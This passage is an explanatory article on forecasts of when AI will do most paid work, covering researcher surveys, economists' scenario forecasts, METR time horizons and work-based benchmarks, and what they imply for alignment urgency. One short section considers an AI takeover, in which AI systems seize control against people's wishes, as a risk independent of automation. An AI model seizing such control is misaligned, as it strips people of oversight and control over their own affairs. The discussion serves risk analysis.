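# Forecasts that AI will do most productive work, and what they imply for the urgency of AI alignment

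## What is being forecast and why it bears on alignment

Forecasts of labour automation are estimates of when artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do most or all of the work that people now do for pay. AI researchers give dates in surveys, economists estimate how such machines would affect growth and wages, and AI companies plan around dates of their own. The dates range from a few years away to the next century. They matter for economic policy and for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, wrote in 2026 that powerful systems must remain safe, "aligned with human intent" and subject to human control. Existing methods for achieving this are imperfect, and the argument for urgency is that little time remains to improve them if machines will soon do most of the world's work.

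How good that argument is depends on what exactly happens on the forecast date, and forecasters mean quite different things by it.

Most of these forecasts divide work into tasks. A task is a unit of work, such as reviewing a contract, and an occupation is a bundle of tasks. *Scenarios for our Economic Future* is an interactive model of the US economy in 2030 from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It uses nursing as an example and sorts a nurse's tasks into those that AI leaves unchanged, augments or automates, plus new ones that it creates. Automation means that a machine does the task in place of a person, while augmentation means that it helps a person do it. The same system can do either. A nurse might use it to tidy up patient notes, or a hospital might let it write the notes from a recording.

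### Three claims behind one date

A forecast that AI will do most jobs by 2035 could mean that some system will be able to do the work, that it will do so for less than people cost, or that employers will have handed the work over. A model that reviews contracts as well as a lawyer is still too expensive if it needs $500 of computing and checking to save $300 of the lawyer's time. Even if that cost fell to $50, the firm might leave the work with the lawyer because its insurer wants a human signature or because nobody has put the old files into a form the model can read.

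In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in products and workflows, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. They point out that a researcher who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, defined below) by 2030 does not contradict an economist who expects little effect on jobs before 2045, since one forecast is about a capability and the other about its consequences. Their scheme has no separate stage for cost, although an employer's decision to automate usually depends on it. Economists have begun to pay more attention to this. According to *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026), early research on AI and jobs focused on which tasks machines could technically do, while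 recent work focuses on when automating them is profitable.

The gap between what AI can do and what it is used for is partly measurable. In March 2026 Anthropic took ratings, first published in 2023, of which tasks a language model could make at least twice as fast, and compared them with records of what people used Claude for at work. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up 94% of tasks by this standard, while Claude covered 33%. Authorising drug refills, for instance, has the top rating for feasibility, yet Anthropic had not seen Claude do it. The comparison is rough, because the 94% includes tasks where the models could only have helped a person work faster, the ratings predate several generations of better models, and the 33% leaves out competitors' products. Still, the gap is large enough that it is unsafe to assume AI will be doing a task as soon as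 it is able to. Part of the reason is that the most valuable uses often required companies to reorganise roles and workplaces first, as Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports from 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude.

Confusion between these claims is at least sixty years old. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, forecast that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts of early AI forecasts, dates the line to 1960, though writers often give 1965, and found that its second half has been neglected. Simon's sentence begins with "Technologically", but in the next, which begins with "Economically", he expected people to keep the jobs where their comparative advantage was greatest, such as manual work in rough surroundings and face-to-face service. Langlois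 (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes the arithmetic behind this. If computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at sums but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation, a company will employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers, even though computers are faster at both tasks.

The twenty years passed without such machines. A leading expert can be wrong by decades about when a capability will arrive, which is a good reason not to trust a forecast on confidence alone. The failure does not show that today's forecasts are wrong too. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* identifies a selection bias in that inference. A forecast of "within twenty years" made in 1960 has had time to fail, while one of "within a hundred years" has not, so the known failures are disproportionately short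 forecasts, however good the whole set was. The reasons behind the forecasts also matter. Muehlhauser recounts that some early researchers believed a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human intelligence. That idea failed, but a forecast that rests on something else has to be judged on its own evidence.

The economic half of Simon's forecast did better. Langlois judges that the predictions in the 1960 essay "hold up remarkably well". That supports the economics less than it seems to, because for most of the time since then machines could not do the remaining human work at any price, and nobody has yet seen how people fare against machines that can.

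### The thresholds that forecasters use

The most careful definitions come from Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. They define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They define full automation of labour as the point when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions come with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so either threshold could be reached before machines have replaced any workers.

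Both also exclude work for which being human is itself an advantage. The survey's example is serving on a jury, where the law could still require a person even if a machine might weigh the evidence better. Being human could also be an advantage for a priest or a wedding singer, so full automation of labour, in this sense, could still leave many people in paid work.

Both definitions include physical work, since "every task" includes laying bricks, but it is less certain that respondents read them that way. They dated full automation of labour about seventy years later than HLMI, although a machine that can do every task would seem able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Their guesses include that people pictured physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about tasks, or that they answered about adoption despite being told not to. Specialists make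 the second mistake too. In the summary of a report that warns against confusing capability with deployment, Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as requiring "economic deployment".

AGI has no single definition. OpenAI's 2018 charter gives the best-known one, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This bar is lower than HLMI in one respect, because "most" replaces "every". It also has no cost condition, so a system that outperformed people at ten times their wages would qualify. The charter makes no exception for jurors and does not mention physical work, though plumbing and nursing are economically valuable. Sarma and colleagues object that the definition leaves open which tasks count and what "most" means. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (April 2026) reported that new principles from OpenAI's chief executive,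 Sam Altman, put less weight on AGI and more on present concerns.

Other definitions cover only cognitive work. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) defines AGI as AI that can do any cognitive work people can do, and separately assumes that robots able to do the physical work will follow soon after. A reader who doubts the assumption about robots can still accept the definition, but has to drop the conclusions that depend on both.

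### Most of what?

"Most labour" can refer to tasks, hours, occupations or wages, and these measures can give very different results. For example, an invented economy has 100 workers, all working the same hours, in four occupations with ten listed tasks each. One AI system has automated some of the tasks. The last column gives the share of each worker's time that those tasks used to take.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly pay | Tasks automated | Share of time automated |
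|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims clerk | 10 | $25 | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Financial analyst | 20 | $100 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Nurse | 20 | $40 | 6 of 10 | 20% |
| Cleaner | 50 | $16 | 2 of 10 | 4% |

The AI has automated 26 of the 40 tasks, or 65%. It has replaced the working time of 32 of the 100 workers, or 32% of hours (10 clerks, 16 analysts, 4 nurses and 2 cleaners). Only one of the four occupations has disappeared entirely, and it employed a tenth of the workforce. Wages for all the work used to total $3,850 an hour, and $2,042 of that, or 53%, was for work the AI now does.

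AI does most of the work in this economy if one counts tasks or wages, but about a third or less if one counts hours or occupations. People could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about whether AI does most of the work. The task count is especially unreliable because it depends on how finely each job is divided. Describing the cleaners' work as thirty tasks, six of them automated, would lower AI's share of tasks from 65% to 50% without changing anyone's work.

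The same pattern appears in real data. In 2020, Dingel and Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely from home, but that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages because they pay better. In January 2026, Anthropic recalculated how much of each occupation AI covers, accounting for how often Claude succeeds and how much time each task takes. By this measure, data entry keyers and radiologists were more affected than a simple count of tasks suggested, and teachers and software developers were less affected.

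A forecast about hours can also be ambiguous, because it can refer to hours that people no longer work or hours that machines work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, were working six hours for every hour an employee worked, or about 86% of all hours worked at the company. Yet Anthropic was still hiring, though junior technical posts made up a smaller share of its hiring, and human attention had become the limit on what the agents could achieve. Reading everything their agents wrote would have taken even non-technical staff half the working week.

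### From a date to a reason for urgency

The inference from an automation forecast to the urgency of alignment has six steps:

1. Capability: AI becomes able to do most work.
2. Cost: it does the work for less than people charge.
3. Adoption: firms and governments hand the work over.
4. Income: earnings move from workers to the owners of machines.
5. Influence: people whose work nobody needs lose their hold on decisions.
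6. Urgency: alignment work therefore has to succeed before that happens.

One can accept any of these and reject the next. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) reports widespread and fast-improving AI capabilities, based on thousands of workers' evaluations of AI on tasks from the labour market. It also stresses that its results do not measure adoption, and that automating some of a job's tasks may raise or lower pay for the rest, depending on the expertise involved.

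The income step concerns the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital. Korinek argues that wages have risen about twentyfold since the Industrial Revolution because labour was the scarce input in production, and that labour would lose that role if machines could replace it. But workers can earn more even as their share falls. If the labour share drops from 60% to 30% while the economy triples, workers earn 50% more in total. Someone can also accept that wages will collapse and still expect votes, taxes and widespread ownership to keep people in charge. Others doubt this and fear gradual disempowerment, a slow and lasting loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture.

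Advances in AI capability can also make alignment urgent before AI does most productive work. A takeover, in which AI systems seize control against people's wishes, would not require AI to have replaced many workers first. Sarma and colleagues note that dangerous capabilities can have consequences before wide deployment, and may appear before AGI under any definition. Slow adoption therefore delays the risks that come from AI's economic role, but it might not delay a takeover. An economist's forecast of little change in employment before 2045 is not, by itself, a reason to put off alignment work.

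In its charter, OpenAI ties a safety promise to a forecast of this kind. It promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Whether the promise applies therefore depends on how likely the project is to succeed by a given date, and on how much work counts as "most" work.

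## Asking experts when machines will do the work

The most direct way to estimate when work will be automated is to ask people who know the technology. AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who have published at leading AI conferences since 2016. In the October 2023 round, run by Grace and colleagues, the combined responses gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. That year was calculated from the responses, and it may be that no respondent named it.

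### How answers become a date

Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability. Half received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and estimated the probability for each.

To each person's three points Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that starts at zero today and climbs towards certainty:

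$$F_i(t)=\frac{1}{\Gamma(k_i)}\int_0^{t/\theta_i}x^{k_i-1}e^{-x}\,dx$$

Here $F_i(t)$ is respondent $i$'s probability that the machines will exist within $t$ years, $k_i$ sets the curve's shape and $\theta_i$ stretches it along the time axis. They then averaged the curves year by year. The published date is the year the average reaches 50%.

Suppose three researchers think the machines are 50% likely to exist within 10, 20 and 200 years, and that each forecast follows an exponential distribution, the simplest kind of gamma distribution. After about 25 years, the first researcher is 83% sure that the machines exist, the second 59% and the third 8%. These probabilities average 50%, so the group's date is about 25 years away, although the mean of the three individual dates is 77 years. If the third researcher had answered "never", the group's date would have moved only to 29 years. Grace and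 colleagues did get such answers, and entered them as 100 million years. Averaging the probabilities keeps a few extreme answers from dominating the result, but the resulting date doesn't show how widely the researchers disagree.

### Two questions, seventy years apart

HLMI and full automation of labour lie far apart in all three published rounds of the survey.

| Year of survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of full automation of labour | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
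|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

These results are now dated. *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) mentioned a fourth round from 2024 with "results coming soon", so the 2023 figures were still the latest in October 2025.

Logically, full automation of labour should come no later than HLMI, but respondents put it 77 years later in the 2016 survey, 104 years later in the 2022 survey and 69 years later in the 2023 survey.

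Both questions were about feasibility, so the seventy-year gap between the answers doesn't show how long AI researchers expect adoption to take, although Sarma and colleagues come close to reading it that way. The wording on full automation is, if anything, the more lenient of the two, because it requires only that the machines "could be built".

Besides possible misreadings, Grace and colleagues point to two differences between the questions. First, only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. That would explain the seventy-year gap only if respondents thought a severe disruption was rather likely. Second, before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last.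 Thinking about that occupation may have made it harder to imagine machines doing every job.

The occupations they named also count against physical work as the explanation for the gap. The most common answers were computer and mathematical jobs, followed by the sciences. Respondents to the same survey gave even odds, on the whole, that a robot could wire a new house within 17 years and that an AI would routinely prove publishable theorems within 22.

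The late date is also sensitive to small changes in respondents' answers, because the average probability of full automation rises slowly, from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, or about half a percentage point a year. If respondents had given probabilities five points higher throughout, the 50% date would have been about a decade earlier. The HLMI curve rises about four times as fast, so the same change would move its date by two or three years.

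The wording of the question also affects the answers. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it at 34. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weighted both equally, and their 2047 forecast is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057. They also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was worded. People can cite this survey to argue for urgency on the assumption that HLMI will arrive before 2050, or to argue that there is a century to spare, so neither argument should rest on the survey alone.

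### Who answers

Early surveys had a selection problem. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) criticises a survey by Müller and Bostrom in which 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, a field whose members might be expected to think it will arrive early. Only 29 came from a list of the most cited AI authors.

AI Impacts avoids this by inviting everyone who recently published at the chosen venues, and by describing the topic vaguely in its invitations. In 2023, 15% of the researchers it reached took part. Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents, and found that researchers in industry were 61% as likely to take part as the average. That could skew the results if people inside the companies expect faster progress. HLMI dates did not differ significantly by citation count or years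 in the field, but they did by where respondents had studied. Those with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest.

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a separate survey from late 2019, reports even odds of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. That is almost the same date as in the AI Impacts rounds before and after it, which is some evidence that the older dates were not peculiar to one sample. The 2019 survey's definition was slightly easier to meet, since it covered "every or almost every task".

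The sudden move in 2023 is harder to interpret because the HLMI date came forward by 13 years, while the dates for 32 narrower tasks on the way to it came forward by only one year on average. The dates for 11 of those tasks moved later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out since the previous round, and they may have changed researchers' general mood as much as their specific expectations.

### Separating the pace of AI from its effects

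AI researchers have no special knowledge of how an economy would adapt to the machines they forecast. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues therefore asked separate questions about AI progress and its economic effects. From October 2025 to February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.

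Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews like a good doctoral student, handles half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day, and can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate progress:** AI is a collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
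- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days and outperforms all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers, while robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if an AI system could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios therefore specify the first two steps of the inference, capability and cost, but respondents had to judge adoption themselves. Karger and colleagues reminded them that regulation, social norms or technical integration could delay adoption.

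Economists gave moderate or rapid progress an average probability of 61.4%. All the groups then forecast what they actually expected to happen to the economy, and what they would expect under each of the three scenarios. The table compares their actual expectations with their forecasts for rapid progress. The participation rate, which is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% in early 2025.

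| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
| Annual growth 2045–49, actual expectation | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual growth 2045–49, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
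| Participation 2050, actual expectation | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation 2050, rapid progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Under rapid AI progress, economists expected growth of 3.3% a year in 2025–29, compared with 2.5% in their actual expectations, and a participation rate of about 59% at the start of 2030. An extra percentage point of growth would make the economy 25% larger by 2050 than economists actually expect. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in participation to AI, or about 10 million jobs, and the rest mainly to an ageing population. They calculate AI's share by subtracting the participation forecast under rapid progress (55.0%) from the one under slow progress (59.2%) and applying the difference to 270 million adults.

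The economists behind these medians were quite uncertain. In the rapid-progress scenario, the typical economist's 80% range was 1% to 7% for growth in the late 2040s and 45.5% to 61% for labour force participation in 2050. Participation of 45.5% would mean tens of millions of people out of the labour force.

This sample also has a selection problem. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, but only 3% completed the questions, which took eight hours on average, compared with about 16 minutes for the AI Impacts survey. The economists who completed them were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting the answers to correct for this had little effect on the growth forecasts and somewhat more on the participation forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the group as "69 leading economists".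 Most were established researchers, but only two came from the pool of Nobel laureates and other well-known names.

### What the experts disagree about

Two people can disagree about growth in 2050 because they expect different AI, or because they expect the same AI to have different effects. Cunningham had argued in 2025 that the disagreement is mostly about the AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the total spread of the forecasts, measured as variance, into four parts. These are the results for economists:

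| Source of the spread | Growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the outcome in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about the outcome in a given scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.2% |

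Most of the spread comes from each economist being very unsure, rather than from disagreement between them. Where economists do disagree, they disagree far more about the effects of a given level of AI than about how likely that level is. Karger and colleagues conclude, contrary to Cunningham, that experts disagree more about the economics than about the technology.

The arithmetic behind the last row of the table limits that conclusion. Let $p_i$ be the probability that economist $i$ gives to rapid progress, and let $\Delta$ be the difference that rapid progress makes to the outcome, averaged over the group. The contribution of disagreement about the pace of AI is then

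$$\Delta^2 \times \mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

If the group thinks that rapid progress would change little, $\Delta$ is small, and even extreme disagreement about the pace of AI adds almost nothing to the spread of growth forecasts. For growth to 2030, the published figures imply that $\Delta$ is about one percentage point. If 14% of the economists were certain of rapid progress and the rest were certain that it would not happen, with everything else unchanged, they would disagree about as much as they could while keeping the same average probability. Even then, their disagreement about the pace of AI would account for only about 5% of the spread, well below the 16% that comes from disagreement about effects.

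An invented example in the study shows the opposite case. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth. Both expect growth of about 2% otherwise. Here disagreement about the pace of AI contributes 11% of the variance, and disagreement about its effects contributes 3%. Cunningham may therefore be right about people who think advanced AI would transform growth, while Karger and colleagues are right about their economists. Those economists still disagreed about the pace of AI. A quarter of them gave slow progress a chance below 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

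Karger and colleagues also note that respondents could picture different things under the same scenario label, so that a disagreement about AI would look like a disagreement about economics. They think the effect is small, because respondents' written explanations mostly departed from the scenarios in the same direction. The calculation also merges slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so it treats disagreement about which is likelier as disagreement about effects. That probably matters little for growth to 2030, since economists' median forecasts for the two differ by only 0.6 points.

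This result suggests that growth forecasts are a poor guide to AI capabilities, and so to the urgency of alignment. An economist who expects 2.5% growth may still think AI is more likely than not to be doing a week's software work by 2030.

### Whether economists took rapid progress at face value

Growth of 3.5% is modest for a world in which machines do most tasks better than people at the same cost. Some authors have discussed growth of around 30% a year in such a world, and no group in the survey predicted anything close to that. Either the respondents accepted the scenario and expected other things to limit growth, or they did not fully imagine it.

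The forecasts for 2030 cannot settle this. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the growth forecast covers 2025 to 2029 and the participation forecast is for the start of 2030. Most of the period would be over before AI reached that level. The forecasts for 2050 are a better test because they leave two decades for the effects to appear.

Economists did consider the rapid-progress scenario, and expected it to produce a different economy by 2050. They thought generative AI would assist with 62% of working hours, against 25% under slow progress, and that labour's share of output would fall to 45%, against 52%. Their written explanations for forecasting modest growth mostly concern slow and uneven adoption, which is a reasoned position. The median AI expert also expected growth of just 5.3%.

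But some respondents seem to have assumed a weaker version of the scenario. Those who departed from its text usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics, even though the text specifies robots that can work in any home or factory. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents relied too heavily on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. Economists expected white-collar jobs to make up about the same share of the labour force in 2050 as today, even though AI in the scenario has outperformed paralegals and clerks since 2030.

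When a survey specifies what AI can do but not how widely it is adopted, a low growth forecast could mean either that economists expect obstacles to adoption or that they have failed to imagine the effects of such AI. Researchers could ask the same economists to assume that machines already do, say, 80% of today's work. If they still forecast growth of 3.5%, slow adoption could not be the reason.

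### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A one-off survey also cannot show whether experts change their minds as AI improves, so in June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up a panel that answers a new survey each month for three years. Its members are computer scientists, economists and people from AI companies and policy research. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in total.

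The panel's survey asked experts what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030, as *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) points out. The panel's first headline, in *Introducing LEAP*, was instead that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. These are different quantities, because an expert who was certain that a quarter of the panel would choose rapid progress and the rest moderate progress would answer 25%, while seeing no chance that a majority would choose rapid progress.

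A critic commenting on titotal's post *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* objected that even the slow scenario was more optimistic than many forecasts at the time. People who expected less progress than that had no lower option to choose. Offering three options may also nudge people towards the middle one, and in the study by Karger and colleagues, three of the four groups gave moderate progress the highest average probability. These problems make the exact percentages less reliable, but they matter less for comparisons between groups or dates that use the same scenarios.

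In February 2026, the panel answered a shortened version of the survey by Karger and colleagues. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the original sample. The median was 23% rather than 15% among AI experts, and 15% rather than 10% among superforecasters. Opinion may have been moving towards faster progress, since the panel answered later than most of the original respondents, who had been submitting forecasts since October. The forecasts may also differ simply because the two samples contain different people.

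Economists on the panel thought very capable AI was about twice as likely as the original sample did, but the two groups' forecasts of its consequences differed much less. Assuming rapid progress, the panel's economists expected growth of 4.0% in the late 2040s, against 3.5% in the original sample, and both groups put participation in 2050 at 55%.

The panel's computer scientists, a group the original study did not include, forecast lower labour force participation than the economists did. Their median forecast for 2050 under rapid AI progress was 50%, and a quarter of them expected 30% or less. They know more than economists about what such AI systems could do but less about how labour markets adjust, so it is not obvious whose forecasts deserve more weight.

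### Track record

Experts' past accuracy would be a better guide than their credentials, but few records of it exist so far. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and no forecast of full automation has reached its predicted date.

Experts have tended to be too cautious on narrower questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier study in which both specialists and superforecasters underestimated progress on three standard tests (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY).

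People who expect HLMI soon have been better at forecasting over short periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined forecasts by a group in which half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040. Their median forecast for 2025 was mostly accurate on tests related to AI research. This is some reason to take early dates seriously, though predicting test scores a year ahead is much easier than predicting when machines will be able to do every job.

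All of these results concern what AI can do, so they do not show whether economists' forecasts about growth and employment are right. The earliest of those forecasts is for 2030.

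## Extrapolating from what AI systems can do now

Forecasters can also measure what AI systems do today, work out how fast the results are improving, and calculate when they will reach a particular level, such as the test score at which AI could replace a software engineer. Anyone can check the measurements and the growth rate against data, but the choice of level is mostly a matter of judgement, because no system has reached it yet.

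### The length of task that AI can complete

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, the length of the tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, which the AI often finishes several times faster than a person would.

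METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to do most of them against the clock. Each AI system then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs to do the task, $h$ is the system's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, that probability is 50%. METR also reports the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% probability of success.

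GPT-5's horizon, the task length at which it had a 50% chance of success, was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but its chance of success varied widely among tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have since grown much longer. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists GPT-5.2 at about 5.9 hours and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, after METR corrected an initial figure of 14.5. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR added that model in May and warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. When METR evaluated a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in November, it relied mainly on other evidence. METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step forward based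 on its performance on a task called Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic.

The growth rate is also uncertain. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled every 196 days, or roughly seven months, and METR (2026) found the same rate after enlarging its set of tasks in January. But growth has been faster recently. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January data, estimates it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling in under four months, compared with threefold a year before 2024. The commentary predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, on the grounds that AI companies have been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and cannot keep doing so once it takes up a large part of their computing budgets.

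Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, the two growth rates give these dates:

| Time horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working week (40 hours) | Early 2027 | Autumn 2026 |
| A working month (167 hours) | Spring 2028 | Spring 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | Mid-2030 | Mid-2028 |

None of these rows gives the date when AI could do most jobs. METR warns against that reading even for an eight-hour horizon, partly because its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, with complete instructions and answers that software can score. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

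Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found similar exponential trends outside software but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the trends are parallel, a field where the horizon is a hundred times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which is a little over two years at the faster rate and almost four at the slower one. The larger problem is that in some kinds of work, the length of a task may not predict whether AI can do it.

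### Two tests built from paid work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music arrangements and data analysis. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less. An AI system receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

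When the test came out in 2025, the best system passed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 15.8% in the summer of 2026. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites figures from Anthropic showing that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

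Part of the early rise could have come from better testing conditions. By the summer, the budget for each project had risen from $30 at launch to $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and a second AI agent checked the work and sent it back for revision. The time limit also rose, from one hour per project in the first round to up to 24 hours later. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that Claude Opus 4.5 had much more time and software than the first systems and still passed only 4%. Most of the later gain therefore seems to come from better models.

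The Center for AI Safety also tried to apply METR's method to these projects and found that it did not work, because AI systems were no less successful on projects that had taken people longer. The systems could finish in minutes some digital art or programming that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or playtest a live video game, which a skilled person does quickly. A system with a one-week time horizon in software may therefore fail at other work that takes a person an hour.

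OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of occupations, with tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. Other experts then compared AI and human versions without knowing which was which. In the first results, from 2025, the experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of cases, as Gizmodo reported. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

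Newer rankings are harder to compare with human work. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1* gives Claude Opus 5.5 the highest rating, 1866, followed by Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. These ratings compare AI systems with one another, so they don't show how often any of them beats a professional. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement omits GDPval and reports other tests of professional work. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% on one of them, AutomationBench, up from 18.1% for the previous model.

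### From coding uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts advanced AI, has tried to use measurements like these to predict when an Automated Coder will arrive. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The group originally relied on time horizons, but nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would need. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, lowered the requirement from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months.

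In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added forecasts based on AI company revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. It prefers coding uplift, because there is less doubt about what level of it an Automated Coder would need. The simplest version of the model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

$$u(t)-1=(u_0-1)\times 2^{t/d}$$

Here $u_0$ is the uplift today, $d$ is the doubling time in months and $u(t)$ is the uplift after $t$ months. If an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of $u^*$, it arrives after

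$$T=d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u^*-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

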